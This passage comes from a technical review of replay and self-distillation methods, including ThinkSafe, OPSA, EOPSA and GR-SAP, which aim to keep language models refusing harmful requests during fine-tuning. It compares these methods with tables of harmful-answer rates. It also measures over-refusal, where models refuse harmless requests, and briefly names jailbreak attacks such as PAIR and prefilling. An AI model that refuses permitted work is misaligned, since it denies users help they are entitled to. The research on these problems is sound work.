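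GRPO caused the least forgetting. Training on the initial model's answers caused considerably more forgetting for a similar gain on the new task. On instruction following, training on the larger model's answers could produce a bigger gain than GRPO, but caused even more forgetting than training on the initial model's answers. Chen and colleagues got similar results in most settings after removing the KL penalty that GRPO often includes to hold the model near its starting point, which suggests that the penalty isn't the main reason for GRPO's advantage.

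One proposed explanation comes from a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Fitting fixed data stretched the model's curves and drew probability away from the old one, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the target. Learning from the model's own samples moved only the new curve and left the old one largely intact. When the model had only one curve, the result reversed, and it lost slightly more when learning from its own samples (0.70 against 0.64). The explanation therefore depends on old and new behaviour being fairly separate inside the model, which is plausible but hard to check.

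Chen and colleagues conclude that answers from the initial model alone are "not enough", and that generating new ones at the start of each epoch reduces forgetting substantially. This result may not carry over to replay, because their data taught the new task. Replay answers are meant to preserve the initial model's behavior, so it helps that they come from that model. If the drifting model rewrote them every epoch and trained on them with next-token loss, the gradients would again average out to zero, and the replay set would hold the model wherever it had drifted to. The drifting model can usefully write the answers only if the frozen initial model still supplies the target probabilities.

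### Answers to harmful requests

A reference model can write good refusals only if it refuses harmful requests. Rewriting doesn't solve this, because it needs a safe answer to start from. ThinkSafe, OPSA and EOPSA are recent methods for getting safe answers, or safe probabilities, from a model that often complies. All three restore or add safety to make the model safer than it was, whereas replay aims to keep it as safe as it was. Their experiments start with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and often answer harmful requests. The experiments don't involve a customer's task.

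In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) place an instruction before each harmful prompt telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and refusal, and a guard model, Llama-Guard-3, discards any response it classifies as unsafe. They then train the model on the remaining responses, paired with the original prompts without the instruction, so that it learns to refuse without being told to. For harmless prompts, the model answers normally. A frozen copy of the model generates all the responses once, before training begins.

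Lee and colleagues make the distribution argument more precise. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the frozen model's distribution over answers to a prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that its answer passes the guard, and $p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$ its distribution over the answers that pass. For any other distribution $r$ made up entirely of passing answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+}_{\text{ref}})$$

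The first term is the unavoidable change needed to make the model safe on that prompt. It is about 0.11 if the model already refuses 90% of the time and about 1.61 if it refuses 20% of the time. The second term is the extra change from using safe answers from another source, and it is zero only when $r$ is the model's own distribution of safe answers.

ThinkSafe's refusal instruction may lead the model to use words it would not otherwise choose. Lee and colleagues prove that ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than an external teacher does, provided this effect is small enough. As indirect evidence, they report that for Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's training text had a perplexity of 1.55, against 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples that a larger model wrote. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so less varied refusals could explain some of the gap.

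ThinkSafe was compared with STAR-1 and with SafeChain, another dataset written by a larger model. The harmful rate below is the average percentage of unsafe answers on the test sets HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. Over-refusal is the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused, and reasoning is the average accuracy on four maths and science tests.

| Model | Training answers | Harmful rate | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
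|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 25.96 | 0.40 | 76.08 |
| | SafeChain | 38.86 | 1.20 | 78.68 |
| | STAR-1 | 18.32 | 6.80 | 78.59 |
| | ThinkSafe | 5.60 | 1.20 | 78.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | None | 52.01 | 0.40 | 67.68 |
| | SafeChain | 44.43 | 1.60 | 64.07 |
| | STAR-1 | 14.12 | 12.00 | 64.51 |
| | ThinkSafe | 24.92 | 1.60 | 67.57 |

On Qwen3-8B, training on the model's own answers made it far safer than training on the other two sources did, and reasoning scores hardly differed among the three. On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 gave safer results but lowered the reasoning score by about three points and made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. These datasets also differ in their prompts and in the instructions used to generate the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the answers.

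Lee and colleagues used the same refusal instruction to generate data from two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen's answers improved the DeepSeek model's overall safety score, which averages harmful rates and over-refusal, by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when the DeepSeek model was trained on its own answers. But exchanging data lowered both models' reasoning scores, with Qwen's falling by 22.6 points. This is fairly strong evidence that training on a model's own answers protects its other abilities, but it also suggests that a better-behaved model's answers can be better for training refusals.

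Much of ThinkSafe's improvement comes from the refusal instruction. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five ordinary answers to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's overall score, where lower is better, went from 19.6 to 21.3, compared with 4.5 for ThinkSafe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance of passing this filter, so almost all the remaining prompts are ones the model already handles, and training on them can't teach it much. This matters less for replay, because a fine-tuner wants to preserve the model's behaviour on the prompts it already handles.

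### Correcting the model's own attempts

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that fixed answers teach refusal poorly, even when the model wrote them. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on its first few tokens, but next-token loss weights every token equally. When they compared an ordinary model with a copy told to be safe, the differences peaked in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. Words such as "Sure" and "Here" accounted for much of the difference.

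Their method, OPSA, lets the model in training write its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with no safety instruction. A frozen copy reads the same answer with a safety instruction $c$ in front of the prompt, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two at every token:

$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

In practice, the method averages this divergence with the divergence in the opposite direction. The correction is large when the model is about to write "Sure" and the frozen copy would refuse, and it is zero when the two copies agree. For harmless prompts, the frozen copy gets a different instruction that encourages it to help.

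The choice of instruction matters a great deal. Fu and colleagues tested 30 candidate instructions by counting how often each changed the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe. They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, more effective instructions led to less harmful behaviour after training. Three instructions per model is a small sample, but counting changed answers requires no training, so it is an easy check for anyone using a refusal instruction.

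Across five models, OPSA beat a reproduction of ThinkSafe by an average of 4.00 points on a combined safety score and 3.04 on reasoning when both used the same source of prompts and full fine-tuning. Both did better on average than training on SafeChain's external answers. The gain was small for the larger models. For example, Qwen3-8B's harmful rate fell from 27.33% before training to 1.12% with ThinkSafe and 1.92% with OPSA. OPSA was much better at resisting attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the answer. But it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's replies.

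*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in this kind of training. If the model has already written a long stretch of an unsafe answer, the frozen copy often continues it instead of recovering, so its later corrections are unreliable. The safety instruction also changes the frozen copy's style, not only its decisions. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, but more than half of that 80% came from tokens irrelevant to safety, such as punctuation and common function words.

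EOPSA therefore cuts the answers short early in training and lengthens them once the frozen copy can reliably recover. It also applies the loss only where the two copies' preferred tokens differ in a way that signals caution, for instance where the model would write "The" and the frozen copy would write "Wait". An LLM judge lists these cases beforehand. On Qwen3-1.7B, this left an average of 7 tokens per example to train on, compared with 797 for OPSA. The share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 54.41% to 91.15% with EOPSA and to 88.71% with OPSA. Its reasoning score fell from 62.79 to 61.73 with EOPSA and to 59.94 with OPSA.

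When a model writes an answer under a refusal instruction, the answer is only partly the model's "own" because the instruction also shapes it. Liu and colleagues show that much of the resulting change is in style, which is the kind of change that self-generated data should avoid.

The papers disagree about whether external teachers produce safer models. Lee and colleagues found ThinkSafe safer than STAR-1 on Qwen3-1.7B: the ThinkSafe model answered 28.74% of HarmBench prompts unsafely, compared with 37.38% for STAR-1. Liu and colleagues report safe answers to 97.5% of HarmBench prompts with ThinkSafe and 99.0% with STAR-1, and STAR-1 led by almost nine points across their four safety tests. Differences in training probably explain part of this, since Fu and colleagues also got better results from ThinkSafe with full fine-tuning than Lee and colleagues did with LoRA. But STAR-1 produced far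 more over-refusal in both comparisons, with a rate of 22.84% in Liu and colleagues' tests compared with 2.62% for ThinkSafe.

Self-generated answers don't prevent over-refusal either. Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from WildJailbreak rose from 0.50% to 14.92% after training with ThinkSafe and to 11.27% with OPSA, although both methods also train on harmless prompts. This increase may be acceptable when the goal is to make an unsafe model safe, but it is a new fault for someone who wants to add a skill and leave everything else unchanged. That person would do better to collect the reference model's ordinary answers and use a refusal instruction only for harmful prompts where those answers are unsafe.

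## How is replay mixed into training, and how much is needed?

After collecting the replay answers, a fine-tuner must decide how many to add to the new task's data and which loss to use on them. A common choice is to make replay about a tenth of the training set and use next-token loss throughout. Experiments on safety suggest that a tenth or less is usually enough, but the choice of loss can matter a lot. One strange result on larger amounts still lacks a good explanation.

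### The mixing ratio and the weight on replay

The mixing ratio, $r$, is the share of training examples that are replay examples. Fang and colleagues used 7,168 examples in total for GSM8K, so their default ratio of 0.1 meant about 717 replay examples and 6,451 maths problems. If every example counts equally, the average loss is $(1-r)L_{\text{task}}+rL_{\text{replay}}$. Dividing by $1-r$ doesn't change which weights minimise it, and gives

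$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{replay}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The weight on replay, $\lambda$, is about 0.11 when $r$ is 0.1, 0.25 when $r$ is 0.2, and 0.43 when $r$ is 0.3.

A fine-tuner can also set $\lambda$ directly, by computing the two losses on separate batches and multiplying the replay loss by $\lambda$. Marek and colleagues did this in most of their experiments, with replay batches a quarter the size of the task batches. In one experiment they set $\lambda$ to 10. Mixing alone would give the same weight only if replay made up 91% of the training set. This makes it hard to compare a mixing ratio from one paper with a weight from another.

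Longer answers also count for more, because Fang and colleagues' formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens. Each answer in their multiple-choice tasks is a single letter, while a refusal might run to 100 tokens. At a ratio of 0.1, replay could then supply roughly nine-tenths of the tokens the model trains on. Averaging the loss within each answer would remove this effect, so it is worth checking whether the training code does this.

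### Why the two losses agree on average

The agreement between next-token loss and KL divergence on the reference model's own answers follows from the definition of KL divergence. For a prompt $x$, with $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $p_\theta$ for the model in training,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

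The first term doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so its gradient is zero. The second is the average next-token loss on the reference model's answers. The two losses therefore have the same expected gradient.

Next-token loss gives a noisier training signal than KL divergence, even for a single token. If the reference model gives the token probability $p$ and the model in training gives it $q$, KL divergence pushes the token's score up by $p-q$. Next-token loss pushes it by $1-q$ if the token was sampled and by $-q$ if it wasn't. Suppose the reference model gives "can't" a probability of 0.6 and the model in training has drifted to 0.3. KL divergence gives a push of +0.3 every time. Next-token loss gives +0.7 in 60% of the sampled answers and −0.3 in the other 40%, which also averages +0.3, but with a standard deviation of 0.49. It takes about 270 sampled answers to reduce the standard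 deviation of the average to a tenth of the average push.

At the start of fine-tuning, when $q$ equals $p$, the gradient of either loss is zero on average, so replay can't stop the first steps of drift. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) approximates the divergence after a small change in the weights, $\phi$, as proportional to $\phi^\top F\phi$, where $F$ (the Fisher information matrix) measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its weights. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the penalty and doubles its gradient. The model drifts until the replay gradient balances the gradient from the new task, and a larger $\lambda$ makes them balance after less drift.

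The agreement is exact only for answers sampled at a temperature of 1, which Marek and colleagues used. Fang and colleagues used 0.8. If the model gave "can't" a probability of 0.6, "cannot" 0.3 and "can" 0.1, sampling at 0.8 would produce "can't" about 66% of the time, and next-token loss would slowly move the model's probability for "can't" towards that figure. The refusals that replace unsafe answers are even further from what the model would ordinarily write, so they change the weights from the first step.

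### How the losses compare on knowledge

Marek and colleagues tested replay on models of several sizes. The smallest had two million parameters and learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it forgot earlier tasks as it learned new ones. When it also trained on examples of those tasks generated by a frozen copy of itself, it forgot none of them.

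They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text with $\lambda=10$. KL divergence prevented forgetting best, whether the replay text was real pretraining data or the model's own writing. Next-token loss did almost as well. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

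The losses differed more when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog. KL divergence worked as well on OLMo 3's pretraining data as on self-generated text, but next-token loss on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-token loss made the model learn an unfamiliar distribution of text, while KL divergence only trained it to keep its predictions the same.

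Next-token loss and KL divergence are interchangeable only if the reference model, the earlier version of the model being trained, wrote the replay text. If the text came from another source, next-token loss pulls the model towards that source's habits from the start of training, whereas KL divergence still compares the model's probabilities with those of the reference model.

Riemer and colleagues nevertheless got good results from next-token loss on outside text. They trained Qwen chat models with LoRA on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and mixed in passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. This greatly reduced forgetting without slowing the new learning, and adding a KL penalty on the task data helped further. OpenWebText may have been closer to what Qwen had learned than OLMo 3's data was to what Llama had learned, but the models, tasks and training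 methods also differed. Testing both replay sources on the same model would show whether this closeness explains the better results.

KL divergence also takes more compute. Riemer and colleagues report a total of about 1.5 times the compute of ordinary full fine-tuning when the penalty covers all the data. LoRA avoids keeping a second copy of the model in memory, since switching off the added matrices recovers the reference model. For a replay set of a few hundred answers, the extra compute is small either way.

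Their KL penalty applied to the task prompts, so replay prompts may not be necessary. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), a penalty on translation data limits changes only on translation inputs. That is true of the formula, but the protection can spread to other prompts because the same weights produce all of a model's answers. Alssum and colleagues tested a related method that keeps a model's internal activations steady on the task data, without any safety examples. After GSM8K training, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 2.7 with this method and 66.0 without it. When they made a fifth of the training data harmful, the score with this method rose to 55.6, compared with 3.5 for a method that replayed safety examples. Replay prompts seem to matter most when the new data directly trains the model not to refuse.

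### How the losses compare on refusals

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two replay losses on refusals, which Marek and colleagues didn't test. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code generation, German summarisation and science questions, one after another. For each task, they added the same 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples. In the replay set, 350 examples paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that sounded dangerous with a helpful answer.

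One version used next-token loss on the written answers, another used logit matching, and a third used both. Logit matching penalises the squared difference between the raw scores that the two models give each token. It resembles KL divergence but is stricter, because it also penalises differences on tokens that neither model would write. The table gives averages over three task orders, and its last two columns show over-refusal on two test sets.

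| Model | Replay loss | Harmful score | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | (Before fine-tuning) | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| | No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| | Next-token | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| | Logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | (Before fine-tuning) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| | No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
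| | Next-token | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| | Logit matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Next-token loss made both models refuse harmful requests much more often, but also made them refuse many harmless ones. Logit matching kept them close to their original behaviour, which is the purpose of replay, though for Mistral that meant still answering nearly half of the harmful requests. None of the losses reduced performance on the new tasks much. Mistral's average code score, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1.

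The written answers came from the WildJailbreak dataset and not from the models, so this doesn't show that next-token loss always causes over-refusal. On self-generated answers, next-token loss should train much the same behaviour as logit matching, and most of the extra refusals should disappear. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test this, but it would take little extra work, because they had already collected each model's own answers to the replay prompts to select the prompts it handled correctly.

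The mix of prompts also affected the result. On Mistral with both losses, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard in the two task orders where it was tried, from 58.8 to 48.0 and from 64.6 to 50.0. The harmful score rose from 8.3 to 13.8 and from 6.7 to 7.9, respectively. A fine-tuner who sees too many refusals could therefore add harmless prompts before reducing the total amount of replay.

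### How much replay is enough?

Very small replay sets can work. Alssum and colleagues used logit matching while training Llama-2-7B on 5,000 GSM8K examples, after replacing a tenth of them with harmful examples. The harmful score was 76.7 without replay, 3.5 with 50 replay examples, 2.4 with 150 and 2.3 with 250. They also cite earlier work which found that safety examples equal to 5% of the task data were enough and that larger shares could cause over-refusal.

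Fifty examples may not be enough for a released chat model, though. Alssum and colleagues aligned the model themselves on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples and replayed examples from that same dataset. A developer's alignment training usually covers much more.

Fang and colleagues varied the mixing ratio from 0 to 0.3 for OLMo 2 and Llama-3-8B. The replay data were the model's own answers, with the unsafe ones revised, and the models trained on them with next-token loss. A ratio of 0.1 was enough on every dataset. After GSM8K training, OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak was 2.94 without replay and 1.67 with it, close to the 1.45 measured before any maths training. After training on MATH, a harder set of problems, replay lowered the score from 3.02 to 1.38.

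With more replay, harmful scores went back up in most cases. Llama-3's score on WildJailbreak after GSM8K training rose from 0.86 to 8.07 as the ratio approached 0.3, and after MATH training it rose from 0.62 to 4.54. Too much replay undid most of the improvement over the original model, but even 8.07 is below the 10.50 that Llama-3 scored before fine-tuning, and far below the roughly 23 it reached without replay.

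### Why would more replay make a model less safe?

Fang and colleagues suggest the cause is "distributional drift", meaning that a large volume of replay text adds noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of replay, because most of the text is the model's own, so more of it should keep the model closer to its original behaviour. They also kept the total number of examples fixed, so a higher replay ratio meant fewer maths problems. At a ratio of 0.3, the model trained on about 5,018 maths problems instead of 6,451, which should have damaged refusals less.

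Another possible explanation is a shortage of revised refusals at the higher ratio. Fang and colleagues tried to make them half of the replay set when there were enough, but unsafe answers usually made up less than 10% of what a model generated. Half of the replay set is about 358 examples at a ratio of 0.1 and 1,075 at 0.3, and the supply could well run out before the larger number. If Llama-3 had 500 revised refusals, for instance, they would fill half of the smaller set but only 23% of the larger one. The rest would be the model's ordinary answers, which move it back towards its original behaviour and its original score of 10.50.

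Other results suggest that the revised refusals produced most of Llama-3's improvement. At a ratio of 0.1, its harmful score averaged over all tests and tasks was 0.58 with the revised refusals and 4.99 when Fang and colleagues removed the unsafe answers instead. Diluting the revised refusals could therefore plausibly raise the score a lot. But this explanation works only if the share of revised refusals matters more than their number, because dilution wouldn't reduce the number.

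Some fairly cheap experiments could separate these explanations:

- Keep the revised refusals at the same share of the replay set for every ratio. If harm no longer rises, dilution was the cause.
- Keep the same 717 replay examples and raise $\lambda$ from 0.11 to 0.43. If harm still rises, the volume of replay text can't be the reason.
- Keep all the maths problems and add replay on top, so that the amount of task data doesn't change with the ratio.

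### What the safety bound says about the ratio

Fang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the safety gap, which is how far the fine-tuned model falls short on the original alignment data. They take the bound from *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025). One term is proportional to $1/\lambda$, and the others grow with the difference between the replay set and the original alignment data.

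A short argument shows where a term like $1/\lambda$ comes from. Let $\theta_0$ be the reference model's weights and $\theta^*$ the weights that minimise the combined loss. The combined loss at $\theta^*$ can't be higher than at $\theta_0$, and the task loss can't be negative, so

$$L_{\text{replay}}(\theta^*)-L_{\text{replay}}(\theta_0)\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0)}{\lambda}$$

Training can reduce the new-task loss by at most $L_{\text{task}}(\theta_0)$, which limits how much the replay loss can rise before the combined loss exceeds its starting value. A larger $\lambda$ lowers this limit.

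Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the bound, because $1/\lambda$ falls from 9 to about 2.3 and nothing else in the bound depends on the ratio. Yet Llama-3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose more than ninefold. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, so the true gap can grow even as the limit falls. The bound also concerns loss on the original alignment data, not a guard model's labels, and it applies to an exact solution of the training problem, which a real run may not reach. It further assumes that the replay set consists of the reference model's ordinary answers, which the revised refusals are not. The bound explains why some replay should help, but it can't be used to choose between 0.1 and 0.3.

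*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* also bounds performance on the new task, and this bound gets looser as $\lambda$ increases. This is a theoretical reason not to use more replay than necessary, separate from the rise in harm that Fang and colleagues observed.

### Learning rate and spare capacity

The amount of replay needed probably also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Marek and colleagues trained models with six million parameters on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns, and once the rate was low enough, halving it just doubled the number of steps. With replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target loss much sooner without forgetting much English.

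Fang and colleagues used a low maximum learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, so their finding that a tenth is enough may not hold for someone who trains all the weights at a much higher rate. Short trial runs with a few replay ratios would be a sensible precaution.

Replay also works less well when a model has little room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained one six-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and it could no longer improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Changing $\lambda$ only shifted the trade-off between the two languages. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that started from the same loss, although replay reduced forgetting more than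 size did.

Most small fine-tuning jobs are unlikely to reach this limit, because a few thousand maths problems contain far less new information than a second language. Teaching a small, heavily trained model a large new subject might reach it. If, at every value of $\lambda$, the model either fails to learn the subject or forgets what it knew, a larger model may help more than a better replay set.

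## Does self-generated replay protect safety as well as the original data?

Fang and colleagues conclude that self-generated replay protects safety as well as the original data does. In their method, GR-SAP, a model writes harmful requests and then answers them. In their main experiment, replaying this data kept OLMo 2 about as safe as replaying its original safety data did. But OLMo 2 was the only model whose original data they had, and it lost very little safety even without replay. The other results show fairly clearly that GR-SAP is better than no replay, but not that it matches original data that only the developers have seen.

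### Four models and five harmless tasks

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 separately on each of five tasks. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely ending to a sentence), WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a blank) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Each training set had between 7,168 and 10,240 examples, a tenth of which were replay examples. They ran each combination of model, task and replay source three times.

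The replay examples came from GR-SAP or from one of two public datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails, with the answers labelled unsafe removed. The OLMo 2 experiments also tried the model's original safety data. Every model was tested on prompts from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, and the WildGuard guard model labelled the answers. The table gives the harmful score averaged over these four test sets. Scores after training are also averaged over the five tasks.

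| Model | Before fine-tuning | No replay | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3 | 3.73 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | – | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | – | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 37.25 | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | – | 13.68 |

Fine-tuning without replay raised every model's harmful score, by 0.35 points for OLMo 2, 2.55 for Llama-3, 4.02 for Qwen2.5 and 8.29 for Mistral. With GR-SAP, all four were safer than before fine-tuning. Preserving Llama-3's behaviour alone would have kept its score near the original 3.73, so the drop to 0.58 probably came from the refusals that replaced its unsafe answers. Without those refusals, its score was 4.99, about halfway between its scores before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning without replay.

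The averages also depend heavily on one test set. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 41.54 on WildJailbreak and less than 1 on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, so WildJailbreak accounted for 84% of its total, compared with 70% for Llama-3. The average for these models therefore mostly measures how they handle disguised requests, and Qwen2.5, which averaged 10.70 with GR-SAP, probably still answers many of them.

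### Did the models still learn the new tasks?

The next table gives accuracy on each task after training on it.

| Model | Replay | GSM8K | MATH | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | None | 66.84 | 17.54 | 88.76 | 76.06 | 49.49 |
| | GR-SAP | 67.27 | 17.80 | 88.42 | 75.19 | 49.04 |
| Llama-3 | None | 65.23 | 23.33 | 92.33 | 82.22 | 61.06 |
| | GR-SAP | 65.33 | 23.07 | 91.62 | 81.64 | 61.32 |
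| Qwen2.5 | None | 76.80 | 47.17 | 92.81 | 79.32 | 62.27 |
| | GR-SAP | 77.84 | 46.87 | 92.65 | 77.53 | 62.45 |
| Mistral | None | 55.75 | 13.63 | 94.10 | 82.35 | 56.93 |
| | GR-SAP | 53.65 | 13.57 | 93.78 | 73.09 | 52.71 |

In 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task, GR-SAP either raised accuracy or lowered it by less than a point. Fang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for every model except Mistral. Mistral lost 9.26 points on WinoGrande and 4.22 on MedQA. Its results also varied much more across the three runs, with standard deviations of 8.49 points on WinoGrande and 3.75 on MedQA, compared with 0.94 and 0.24 without replay. With so few runs and so much variation, neither drop is certain.

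An occasional failed run could explain this. When Mistral trained on WinoGrande with BeaverTails as the replay source, it averaged 69.98 with a standard deviation of 16.95. Two runs near 80 and one near 50, the score expected from guessing between two options, would produce those figures. A milder version of this may have happened with GR-SAP. Anyone fine-tuning Mistral this way should check its accuracy on the new task before using it, and repeat the run if the result looks odd.

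### How much does the OLMo 2 comparison show?

OLMo 2's average harmful score was 0.50 with GR-SAP and 0.60 with its original data. The score was slightly lower with GR-SAP after training on the two maths tasks (0.62 vs. 0.78 for GSM8K and 0.50 vs. 0.70 for MATH), and these gaps are larger than the variation between runs. The gaps on the other three tasks were 0.07 points or less and could easily be chance.

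Fang and colleagues suggest that GR-SAP did better than the original data because of the revised refusals and because the model's own text is closer to what it would ordinarily write. The revised refusals can't have mattered much here, since OLMo 2 scored 0.55 with the raw self-generated data, before any filtering or revision. This is good evidence for self-generated replay, because OLMo 2's own uncorrected answers were enough to match the original data on these tests.

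However, there was very little damage to prevent. The 0.35 points that OLMo 2 lost without replay is about one extra unsafe answer in every 290, and on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA it lost no more than 0.21 points. Almost any replay data containing the model's usual refusals might have recovered that. Replaying Aegis or BeaverTails made OLMo 2 less safe, so the experiment can detect harmful replay data, and GR-SAP clearly had no such effect. But the experiment doesn't show whether GR-SAP would still match the original data when fine-tuning does serious damage.

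The test sets further complicate the comparison. Two of them, WildGuard and WildJailbreak, share sources with OLMo 2's original safety data. This should favour the original data, which makes GR-SAP's result more impressive. The other two left even less room for a difference, because OLMo 2 started at 0.33 on BeaverTails and 0.20 on SafeRLHF.

The version of OLMo 2 in the experiment had finished supervised fine-tuning but not the later preference training. Its original data therefore consisted of prompts with written answers, the same form as a GR-SAP replay set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Nobody outside Meta can test whether self-written answers replace Llama-3's comparison data equally well, but researchers could test this with later versions of OLMo 2, whose preference data is public.

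The grading is also a problem because WildGuard both chose which self-generated answers needed revision and scored the trained models. If it wrongly classifies some kind of answer as harmful, training on the replay set makes the model avoid such answers, and WildGuard then scores the change as an improvement. If it misses some kind of harm, those answers stay in the replay set, and similar answers from the trained model don't count against it. The second guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, graded only the models as released, and it gave Mistral's answers to BeaverTails prompts a harmful score of 8.90 where WildGuard gave 31.38. WildGuard's double role matters little for OLMo 2, which did about as well with unrevised answers, but it makes the large improvements in Llama-3 and Mistral harder to interpret.

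### Public safety data can make a model less safe

Mixing in BeaverTails raised Llama-3's harmful score to five times its level without replay. It also seriously harmed OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, even though BeaverTails supplies one of the four test sets and so should contain relevant prompts. Fang and colleagues blame noisy or low-quality examples.

Training on written answers moves a model towards the standard of those answers, whether that standard is higher or lower than its own. Aegis fits this pattern, as it made the three less safe models safer but raised OLMo 2's harmful score from 0.95 to 2.53. A developer's model may already be more careful than whoever wrote the public answers, and replaying its own answers avoids the risk of making it less careful by training on theirs.

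On Mistral, Aegis did slightly better than GR-SAP, with an average harmful score of 12.81 against 13.68. The difference is within the variation between runs, except on WinoGrande, where Aegis scored 9.00 and GR-SAP 12.33. Aegis also preserved far more of Mistral's WinoGrande accuracy, at 80.77. For a model that often complies with harmful requests, a decent public dataset may be the better choice. But GR-SAP was more consistent. On Qwen2.5, for example, the average standard deviation of the harmful score was 0.47 with GR-SAP and 2.98 with Aegis, so a single Aegis run could be much better or worse than the average.

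In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested GR-SAP data. They trained Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and an earlier version of Mistral on the same five tasks, plus programming and translation. They used LoRA and added only one safety example per hundred task examples. Llama-Guard-3-8B then judged the models' answers to prompts from three other test sets. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers with randomly chosen safety examples.

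| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 20.24 | 7.50 | 59.23 | 11.99 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.06 | 13.77 | 50.08 | 9.97 |
| Mistral | 78.75 | 37.77 | 88.31 | 53.67 |

GR-SAP again made all three models safer than training without safety data, this time with a different judge, different tests and far fewer examples. This partly addresses the concern about WildGuard's double role. But Aegis did better on two of the three models, with a large lead on Mistral. (Another table in the paper lists Llama-3 with Aegis at 6.54, also ahead of GR-SAP.) A possible reason for GR-SAP's weaker result is that Fang and colleagues aimed for a replay set in which half the examples were revised refusals, and a random sample would probably contain far fewer.

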